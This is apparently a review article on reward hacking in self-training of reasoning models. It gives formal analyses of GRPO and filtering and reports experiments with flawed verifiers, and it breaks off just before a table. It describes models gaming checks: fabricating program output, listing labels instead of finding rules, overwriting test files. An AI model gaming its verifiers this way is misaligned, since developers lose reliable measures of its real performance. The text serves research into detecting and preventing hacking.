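# Reward hacking and its detection in iterative self-training of reasoning models

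## Self-training rounds, rule-based rewards and what counts as hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a machine learning system's score in ways the score's designers did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) recount a standard example in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The same failure can occur in the training of reasoning models, which are large language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

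Developers often use iterative self-training, in which a reasoning model learns from its own attempts at a set of problems. A fixed program called the verifier scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a stored solution or run code against tests. But a verifier sometimes accepts a response that fails the intended task. Training reinforces this accepted error, or hack, just as it reinforces a correct response.

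### One round of training

In each round, the current model, or "policy", samples several responses to a problem, which differ because each word involves a random draw. The verifier gives each response a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training program then either keeps only the accepted responses or weights each response according to its reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The next round samples from the adjusted model, so whatever the verifier accepted in one round tends to appear more often in the next.

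The simplest form of self-training is fine-tuning on accepted solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. For each problem, the model wrote one line of reasoning and one answer. The researchers kept the reasoning only where the answer matched the stored one, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on what was left, and used the result to generate the next data set. For problems the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. The procedure never checks the reasoning. Questions in CommonsenseQA, one of their data sets, have five choices, so a random guess passes one time in five, whatever reasoning precedes it.

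Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a closely related method, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each task in APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most ten accepted solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data, and restarted fine-tuning from the base model in every round. Repeating the process helped on MATH. One round with three times the data reached 40.3%, while the second and third ordinary rounds reached 41% and 41.9%. On APPS, accuracy on held-out problems fell in the second round although training performance kept rising. The researchers suspect overfitting to a small problem set. If they are right, the gap between training reward and test accuracy can widen even when the verifier has no fault, so a widening gap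 alone is weak evidence of hacking.

They also tried STaR's hints in preliminary experiments, but the hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning. This is unsurprising when the model is given the answer in advance and the filter checks only the answer.

Fine-tuning on accepted solutions throws the failures away. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses them, by training on pairs made of an accepted response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same problem x. It minimizes

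L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference copy, σ the logistic function and β a scaling constant. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 0/1 labels from a rule. Their model averaged 48.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 48.8 and 47.7 for two models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, found that pairs beat accepted-only fine-tuning in most of their settings, and they attribute this to the information in the failures. The pairs inherit the verifier's mistakes, though. If half of the accepted responses to a problem are hacks, a random draw makes a hack the preferred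 example half the time.

The other main form is online reinforcement learning, which overlaps with the first. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-STAR* that iterated fine-tuning becomes an online algorithm once the rounds are short and the optimizer carries its state from one round to the next. The most common online method for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the separate value network that its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains.

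*DeepSeekMath* paired GRPO with a trained reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI switched to rule-based rewards for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model generated new samples every 16 steps, so training included about 650 rounds of sampling and updating. ReST-EM ran only three on MATH, so a flaw in the reward rule had far more opportunities to compound in R1-Zero's training.

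### What the rules check, and what they miss

Final-answer matching is the usual rule in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI had the model put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference. The program ignored the rest of the response. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a response with the right answer may contain wrong steps, but like most authors, they do not separate such responses from those with valid steps. A right answer with wrong steps counts as an accepted error, and so a hack, if the developer wants a valid derivation, but not if the developer wants only the number.

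For code, the rule is a set of unit tests. The verifier runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it misses errors on any input the tests leave out. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list and every test uses a list in ascending order, a program that returns the last element passes every test.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags, added to the accuracy reward with equal weight. If each reward is 1 or 0, a response with correct tags and a wrong answer receives half the maximum. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that format rewards may encourage hacking, and notes that models with a well-designed prompt can learn the format from accuracy rewards alone. Rewards for intermediate behaviour can cause similar problems. *VTool-R1* (2025), on models that use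 image tools while reasoning, reports that rewarding successful tool calls produced calls that superficially met the criterion but contributed nothing to the reasoning. Penalising incorrect calls led the models to avoid the tools altogether.

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong response or by rejecting a correct one. Wrong rejections are common with rule-based verifiers in mathematics. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of them to natural language in the response or the reference answer, which string matching and parsers handle badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with a rule-based verifier to training with a language model as the verifier. The choice of verifier made little difference when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

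A more flexible verifier tends to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rules reject correct answers more often as the trained model gets stronger. Model-based verifiers are more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to hack during training. The paper recommends using rules where they rarely err in either direction and combining the two kinds of verifier elsewhere. DeepSeek-AI similarly says it avoids neural reward models on reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That is defensible as a comparison with trained reward models, but the list example shows that it is too strong as a claim about rules in general.

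Wrong acceptances let reward rise while the work gets worse, whereas wrong rejections hold reward below true accuracy. Wrong rejections also allow harmless inflation, in which reward rises because the model has learned to write its answers in a form the parser can read, with no change in how often it is right.

### The GRPO advantage, worked through

For a prompt with G sampled responses and rewards r_1, …, r_G, GRPO computes for each response an "advantage", the signed weight with which the update pushes its probability up or down:

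A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in response i gets the same A_i. The rest of the objective, which limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference model, contains no information about correctness.

Suppose a model generates eight responses to one problem. The verifier accepts two correct responses and two incorrect ones (the hacks), and rejects the other four. Accepted responses get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each accepted response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each rejected one has −1, so the update gives the hacks the same weight as the correct solutions.

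A perfect verifier would have accepted only the two correct responses, giving a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct response would then get +1.73, and each of the other six would get −0.58. The flawed rule therefore reinforces the hacks instead of discouraging them, and it weakens the reinforcement of the correct solutions by about two fifths. If the verifier instead accepted no incorrect responses but wrongly rejected one of the two correct ones, the accepted response would get +2.65. The rejected correct one would get −0.38, the same as the six incorrect responses.

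*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also favours prompts whose responses vary little in correctness. A single accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight and +3.87 in a group of sixteen. If the only response to pass on a hard problem is a hack, the hack gets that full advantage. When all responses in a group have the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions a small constant that keeps the denominator from being zero.

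### Definitions of reward hacking

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define p as the probability that the verifier accepts a sampled response, p_G as the probability that the response is correct, and p_H as the probability that it is a hack. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so p = p_G + p_H. Mathematical verifiers often reject correct answers, but the assumption isolates the effect of wrong acceptances. The hacked share, q = p_H/p, is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. In the group of eight, p = 0.5, p_G = p_H = 0.25 and q = 0.5. Expected reward equals p and does not depend on q.

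In the broad sense, reward hacking is training that raises reward by making accepted errors more common. The strict sense adds that correctness falls. An invented run shows the difference:

| Checkpoint | p (reward) | p_G (correct) | p_H (hacks) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| End | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

From start to middle, most of the extra reward comes from hacks, but the model also solves slightly more problems, so this is hacking only in the broad sense. From middle to end, reward rises while correctness drops, which is hacking in the strict sense too.

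The strict sense of hacking comes from Skalse and colleagues, who define it for a pair of reward functions, without reference to a training run. Let J_1(π) be the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J_2(π) its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′), meaning that π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. They give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but not the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because no cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

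That second case depends on the robot following a fixed plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. A verifier is therefore hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. On that prompt, a policy that always gives the accepted wrong answer has reward 1 and correctness 0, while a policy that answers correctly half the time and otherwise fails the check has 0.5 on both.

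In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues object that a standard which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive, and they propose a threshold on the true reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the starting model in the table is the reference, the final checkpoint falls below this threshold, at 0.20 against 0.25. If the model had finished at 0.26, the drop from 0.28 would still count as hacking in the strict sense, but the model would have ended no worse than it began.

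The objection has force against judging reward functions by whether they are hackable, but less against how Moya and colleagues use the idea. They ask whether reward is higher and correctness lower at some point in a run than at an earlier point in the same run. Many runs with a hackable verifier may never contain such a pair of points. Finding one requires estimating p_G through audits, which are checks of accepted responses by a source more reliable than the verifier.

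### Measures of variety

Two models with the same average reward and correctness can differ widely in how varied their responses are. Researchers studying self-training often use three measures of variety, and they call a lasting fall in variety "diversity collapse".

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.25 on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. Measured pass@k depends on the verifier's accuracy. If another 25% of attempts were hacks that a flawed verifier accepted as correct, the measured pass@4 would be 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94.

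Answer entropy measures how widely the final answers to one prompt spread. It is −Σ f_a log₂ f_a, where f_a is the share of responses that end in answer a. If four of eight responses give 12, two give 10, one gives 9 and one gives 15, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If all eight give 12, the entropy is zero, whether or not 12 is right.

Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's next-token probabilities, usually averaged over the positions in a response. A position contributes 1.5 bits if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and 0 bits if a single token is certain. Token entropy can stay high while answer entropy is zero, for example when a model's probability is split between "so" and "therefore" at every step but its final answer is always 12.

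## Theory: how a flawed rule gets exploited over repeated rounds

Accepted errors and correct responses earn the same reward, so which becomes more common depends on how the update divides probability between them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward compresses many different behaviours into one score, and that strong optimization then moves the model towards whichever behaviour earns that score most easily. This qualitative account explains why hacks exist, but not when they gain on correct responses. In the formal results, the hacked share can stay the same, fall or rise under the same flawed verifier, depending on the conditions.

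### Ideal filtering

In the simplest model of a self-training round, the new policy is the old one restricted to accepted responses:

π_new(y|x) = π(y|x) / p_x if the verifier accepts y, and 0 otherwise

Here p_x is the probability that the verifier accepts a response to prompt x. Fine-tuning on accepted solutions would produce this policy if it had unlimited samples and the model could fit them perfectly. Dividing by p_x scales the probability of every accepted response equally, so their ratios stay the same. A hack that was four times as likely as the correct response stays four times as likely, and the hacked share on that prompt, q_x, does not change. A second round has no effect because the verifier already accepts everything the model produces.

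The same holds for a gentler update that Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline. It maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Every accepted response gets the same factor, e^(1/β), so q_x again keeps its starting value for any β. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the ideal filter. Li and colleagues use this well-known formula as a null model, so any change in q_x during actual training must have another cause.

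If the verifier accepts every correct response, ideal filtering cannot produce hacking in the strict sense. Correctness on a prompt is p_x(1 − q_x), and filtering raises p_x while q_x stays fixed. But the hacked share over a whole set of prompts can still rise. In an invented training set, half the prompts are easy (p_x = 0.8, q_x = 0.05) and half are hard (p_x = 0.2, q_x = 0.8). One ideal round has this effect:

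| | Accepted | Correct | Hacks | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, before | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hard prompts, before | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| **All prompts, before** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Easy prompts, after | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard prompts, after | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **All prompts, after** | 1.00 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The hacked share stays the same on every prompt but more than doubles overall, because the round raises hard prompts from a fifth of the accepted responses to half, and most accepted responses to hard prompts are hacks. This is hacking only in the broad sense, since correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.575.

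Li and colleagues give the general formula for the rise as −Cov(p_x, q_x) / mean(p_x), with the covariance taken over prompts. Here the rise is 0.1125/0.5 = 0.225, from 0.20 to 0.425. The overall share rises whenever the prompts the model passes least often also have the most hacks among their passes. In Li and colleagues' test environment, filtering alone raises the share by 0.057, so they average q_x over prompts instead of pooling all accepted responses. Anyone who audits a pooled sample of accepted solutions in each round could mistake this effect for a growing preference for hacks.

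Real rounds also use few samples, so the rarer kind of response can be missing from a round's training data by chance. With eight responses to one of the hard prompts, the chance that the accepted ones include at least one hack and no correct response is 0.96⁸ − 0.8⁸, or about 55%. Fine-tuning on those accepted responses would push q_x towards 1. Other draws would lower q_x, and the expected share of hacks among accepted samples remains 0.8.

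### The growth condition for policy gradients

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that raise expected reward, rather than restricting the policy to accepted responses in one step. Moya and colleagues study an idealized version called gradient flow, in which the parameters θ move continuously along the exact gradient of expected reward, g = ∇p. In this model, the acceptance rate p never falls, because its rate of change over training time is ṗ = ‖g‖².

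Correctness is p_G = p(1 − q), so it changes at the rate

ṗ_G = (1 − q)ṗ − p·q̇

The term (1 − q)ṗ is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The term p·q̇ is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted responses are hacks. Proposition 3.1 states that a run contains hacking in the strict sense if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment, that is, p·q̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

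To prove this, suppose correctness is falling at some moment. The gradient cannot be zero, so reward must be rising, and over a short enough interval around that moment, reward ends higher and correctness ends lower. Conversely, if correctness is lower at a later point than at an earlier one, it must have been falling somewhere in between. The last stretch of the invented run in the previous section meets the condition in discrete form. Acceptance rose from 0.70 to 0.80 and q from 0.60 to 0.75, so the gain was 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, the loss was 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12, and correctness fell by 0.08.

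Proposition 3.1 leaves open what makes q grow. To answer that, Moya and colleagues track the log odds z = log(p_H/p_G), which rise exactly when q rises. For each group of responses (correct G, hacked H and rejected N) they define the score s as the gradient of the log of the group's total probability. The score is the direction in parameter space that raises that log-probability fastest. The log odds then change at the rate

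ż = (s_H − s_G) · g

The reward gradient can be written in two ways, because acceptance is both the sum of p_G and p_H and what remains after rejection:

g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H] and g = −(1 − p)s_N

Multiplying the left expression by (1 − p), the right one by p, and adding them gives

g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)]

Substituting this into the rate for z yields the growth condition:

ż = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

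Proposition 3.2 states that, as long as all three groups have positive probability, the hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call q‖s_H − s_G‖² the "hack bias". Hacks make up a fraction q of the accepted responses, so they contribute that fraction of the push towards acceptance. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the scores stay the same. The other term, (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N), called "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures whether a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. If leakage is positive, even learning from correct solutions makes hacks relatively more likely. Negative leakage has the opposite effect.

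When the two scores differ, the bracket is positive if q exceeds a threshold:

q > −leakage / ‖s_H − s_G‖²

Repetition matters because the policy generates its own training data. Above the threshold, each update increases the share of hacks in the next batch of accepted samples, which strengthens the hack bias. But the scores change during training, so growth at one step doesn't guarantee growth at the next.

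### One correct, one hacked and one rejected response

In the smallest useful case, a model has one prompt and three possible responses, each with its own adjustable number, or logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. In the order (G, H, N), the score differences are

s_H − s_G = (−1, 1, 0) and s_G − s_N = (1, 0, −1)

The leakage is their dot product, −1, and ‖s_H − s_G‖² = 2. The bracket is therefore 2q − 1, and

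ż = p(1 − p)(2q − 1) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Training increases the share of hacked responses only if they already outnumber correct ones. The hacked share falls if correct responses are the majority, and doesn't change if the two are equally common (q = 0.5).

This differs from ideal filtering, which multiplies all accepted responses by the same factor. Under the softmax gradient, an accepted response's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the more common response gets the larger boost. The hard prompt from the invented training set, now with just these three responses, shows the difference. The figures follow from solving the gradient-flow equations, and the filtering columns use the KL-penalized version, which reaches each level of acceptance gradually:

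| Acceptance | q, filtering | Correct, filtering | q, gradient flow | Correct, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.064 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.190 | 0.96 | 0.035 |

Under gradient flow, correctness rises, then falls and ends below its starting point, so the run contains hacking in the strict sense. Stopping at an acceptance of 0.50 would have avoided the fall. On the easy prompt, where q starts at 0.05, the same equations lower the share to about 0.02 by the time acceptance reaches 0.95.

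The one-half threshold applies to each prompt separately, and the overall share need not follow it. If every prompt in the invented set has its own three logits, the overall hacked share starts at 0.20 and rises from the first step, because hacks are the majority on the hard prompts and the acceptance rate on those prompts is rising.

A hack with zero probability stays at zero in this model because the policy never samples it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, likewise notes that in practice a policy can exploit a systematic wrong acceptance only if it can produce the response that triggers it. A verifier may therefore contain many faults that never affect a given model.

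### How shared parameters lower the threshold

A language model's responses share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts. As a result, the threshold can be well below one half.

Moya and colleagues show this in a contextual bandit, a problem in which a policy sees a prompt, picks one response from a list and receives a reward. Each of their eight prompts has 16 correct, 16 hacked and 16 rejected responses. Four numerical features describe each response, and the policy has one weight per feature, shared across all prompts. In the first two features, correct responses average (1, −1), hacks average (1, 1) and rejected responses average (0, μ), where the researchers choose μ. The other two features average zero. The first feature thus separates accepted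 from rejected responses, and the second separates hacks from correct responses.

At the start of training, the leakage is −2(1 + μ) and the hack bias is 4q, so hacks gain if q > (1 + μ)/2. Here μ measures which accepted group the rejected responses resemble on the second feature. If they look like correct responses, μ is near −1 and the threshold for q is close to zero, because training the model away from rejected responses also moves it away from correct ones. The threshold is close to one if they look like hacks, with μ near 1.

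The main runs set μ = −0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.25, and start from an acceptance of 2/3. They differ in the starting hacked share:

| Starting q | Leakage + hack bias at the start | Result as reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | Correctness rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 | Correctness rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 + 2.0 = +1.0 | Correctness fell throughout |

Starting from 0.3, the hacked share grew immediately, even though hacks were a minority. At first, rising acceptance added more correctness than the shift towards hacks removed, so the condition in Proposition 3.1 did not yet hold. Leakage stayed near −1 while hack bias kept increasing, and eventually the shift removed more correctness than rising acceptance added. A policy with a small neural network, which learns its own features, produced the same three patterns.

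In another set of runs, Moya and colleagues kept the starting hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the rejected responses. With μ = −1.5, the leakage was positive and correctness fell after a brief rise. With μ = 0.5, the threshold was 0.75, and correctness and reward rose together throughout the plotted range. The starting hacked share is therefore a poor predictor on its own, since two runs can begin with the same acceptance, hacked share and accepted responses, yet only one develops strict hacking. Because the researchers built the features to produce these cases, the runs confirm that the mechanism works as derived but not how often language models have such features.

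Li and colleagues examine sharing between prompts more directly. Suppose the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on a fraction u of prompts, and the policy's average acceptance is V. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average, which pushes its probability up. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below average, which pushes its probability down. If all prompts influence one another equally and the model gives the wrong answer with equal probability on each, the net push is proportional to

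u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Correct answers usually differ from prompt to prompt, so they get little of this mutual support. A wrong answer that passes on every prompt (u = 1) can therefore gain on the correct answer even when it starts much rarer. Sharing suppresses a wrong answer that passes on only a few prompts. As V rises during training, an answer that sharing favoured early can lose that support later.

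They tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the right product and one wrong two-digit string per problem. They varied how many problems shared a wrong string while keeping the total number of errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share averaged 0.128 over prompts. GRPO with groups of eight lowered it by 0.103 on average when every problem had its own wrong string. When all 64 problems shared one, GRPO raised the hacked share by 0.663, making hacks the majority.

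The causal role of sharing is well supported in this setting. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer, in runs that computed exact gradients instead of sampling responses, the effect of a common wrong string disappeared. The size and even the direction of the change are less consistent. Ten exact-gradient runs in which all problems shared one transformer and one wrong string, at the learning rate chosen by the researchers' selection rule, ended with hacked shares from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median below the starting value. The formula u − V also covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other, and the researchers found that the others had a combined effect of about the same size. They had planted the wrong strings in the model through earlier supervised training.

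The same environment shows why a count of verifier errors can mislead. Li and colleagues planted both kinds of wrong string in one model and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. At one learning rate, accuracy was 38 percentage points higher after removing the string common to all problems than after removing the 64 separate strings. At the learning rate their rule selected, the difference was 8 points.

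### When the assumptions fail

Moya and colleagues assume exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects correct responses. If developers add tests during a run, the verifier changes, and the probabilities of correct and hacked responses can jump without a policy update. Changing the mix of prompts has the same effect. Majority-vote reward violates the fixed-verifier assumption in every round because the model's own samples determine which answer passes. The policy may also be able to alter the verifier, for example by overwriting a test file. *Checking the Checkers* describes a "rebound" in such cases, where early hacking attempts fail and become rarer, but hacking later succeeds. This pattern is hard to explain with a theoretical model in which the set of hacks never changes.

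When the verifier rejects some correct responses, correctness can fall even under ideal filtering. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are correct but in a format the verifier rejects, a tenth are correct and accepted, and a tenth are hacks. Filtering raises reward from 0.2 to 1 and lowers correctness from 0.6 to 0.5, while q stays at 0.5. This meets the strict definition of hacking even though the ratio of hacks to accepted correct responses did not change. Proposition 3.2 still describes the split among accepted responses, but total correctness also depends on the rejected ones.

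*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a verifier that makes both kinds of error at random. In this model, the outcome depends on the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the difference is positive, wrong responses die out, and errors only slow the process; a difference of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If it is negative, wrong responses take over. In GRPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, with artificial errors added to the rewards for Python tasks, the direction of learning changed when the difference crossed zero, as predicted.

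This result looks more reassuring than Moya and colleagues' because the two involve different kinds of error. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong responses might accept each one with probability 0.2, or it might always accept the same fifth of them. If the errors are random, a wrong response receives an average reward of 0.2, which is less than a correct response that usually passes. If the errors are fixed, each hack always receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct response, so the growth condition applies. Incomplete unit tests are closer to the fixed kind, since the same faulty program passes whenever the model writes it.

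Actual training also estimates the gradient from a few samples instead of computing it exactly. Rad and colleagues calculate that the resulting fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so going from 8 to 32 responses per prompt halves them. Step size had little effect in Moya and colleagues' bandit, where finite steps with exact gradients stayed within about 0.01 of the continuous solution, even at the largest learning rate tested. It mattered more for the transformer that Li and colleagues trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer. When each wrong string passed on only one problem, the hacked share fell in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and rose in all ten at each of the two highest.

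A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is good or bad. For a run that starts at the reference policy, Moya and colleagues bound the change in the probability of hacks by √((1 − p(0)) / (2β)), where p(0) is the starting acceptance. If p(0) = 0.5, a coefficient of β = 1 allows a change of up to 0.5, while β = 0.04 gives a bound above 1, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. A strong penalty also pulls the hacked share on each prompt back towards its starting value, as the filtering result implies, and this hurts when training would otherwise have lowered that share. In Li and colleagues' runs with a separate wrong string for each problem, raising β to 0.3 stopped the hacked share from falling and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

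## Controlled experiments with flawed external rules

Many researchers regard rule-based rewards as hard to exploit. The reward-design survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls binary outcome rewards a "robust, hack-resistant backbone" for tasks with checkable answers. It rates the risk of hacking as low for rules, medium for trained reward models, and high for rewards that a model derives from its own outputs.

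This ranking is reasonable because a trained reward model learns from a finite set of responses and has to extrapolate once training moves the policy away from them. A rule doesn't extrapolate, and anyone can read its code. In mathematics, a response also has to contain the right answer to pass. In *Countdown-Code*, a study of how hacking arises in programming tasks, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that answer matching in mathematics is so close to the true objective that it leaves no loophole.

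Wang and colleagues disagree, because a rule that checks only the answer also rewards guessing and fabricated reasoning. Pan and colleagues themselves list correct answers reached through wrong steps as a common form of hacking. Their survey covers work up to April 2025, before any of the training experiments below.

### How often mathematical answer checkers err

The measured error rates support Pan and colleagues, at least for final answers. *Checking the Checkers* collects them from many studies, including these:

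| Verifier | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Trained reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

In another study in the review, rule-based checkers reached a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so the hacked share was at most 1%. The same checkers recognized only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

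How often a verifier accepts correct answers depends heavily on how developers configure it. Four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Wrong rejections of this kind modestly lower a trained model's performance. One model finished with a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected them.

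Checkers do accept some wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. This error is systematic, but it's hard to exploit because getting within one of a large number is usually about as difficult as solving the problem.

Almost all of these rates come from running a checker on a fixed set of responses. During training, the policy can move towards responses the checker gets wrong, so a rate that starts low may rise.

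### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately adding errors to an otherwise exact checker. They used a variant of GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, in line with the theory of Rad and colleagues. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

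Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One altered checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Most groups then had no variation in reward, so accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with an exact checker.

Two other checkers gave full reward to any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of the response and still reasoned mostly correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic correctly. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with an exact checker.

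The starting error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that wrongly accepted answers on only one side of the right answer could cause collapse, while the two-sided version, which accepted strictly more wrong answers, caused only a plateau. This is probably because a one-sided rule rewards aiming slightly away from the right answer. The trigger's reliability also matters, as the models did not exploit a word that earned the reward only half the time. A hacked share of 1% at the start of training is therefore reassuring only if the model has no easy way to produce more of the same errors.

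### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

While Egashira and colleagues chose the errors they studied, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a flaw in a standard way of evaluating logical rules. Each task describes a set of trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Correct rules can take many forms, so the usual verifier only checks whether the response gives every listed train the right label, and doesn't compare the response with a reference.

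A response can pass this check without any rule, by stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. To expose such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues check each response a second time after renaming every train and car but keeping colours, lengths and other attributes the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models too. It wouldn't catch a response that identifies each train by an accidental combination of attributes, because renaming doesn't change attributes.

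They ran 16 model configurations on 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, with one response per task. Nearly all shortcuts appeared in the upper two tiers, which have 250 tasks each. The table shows a selection:

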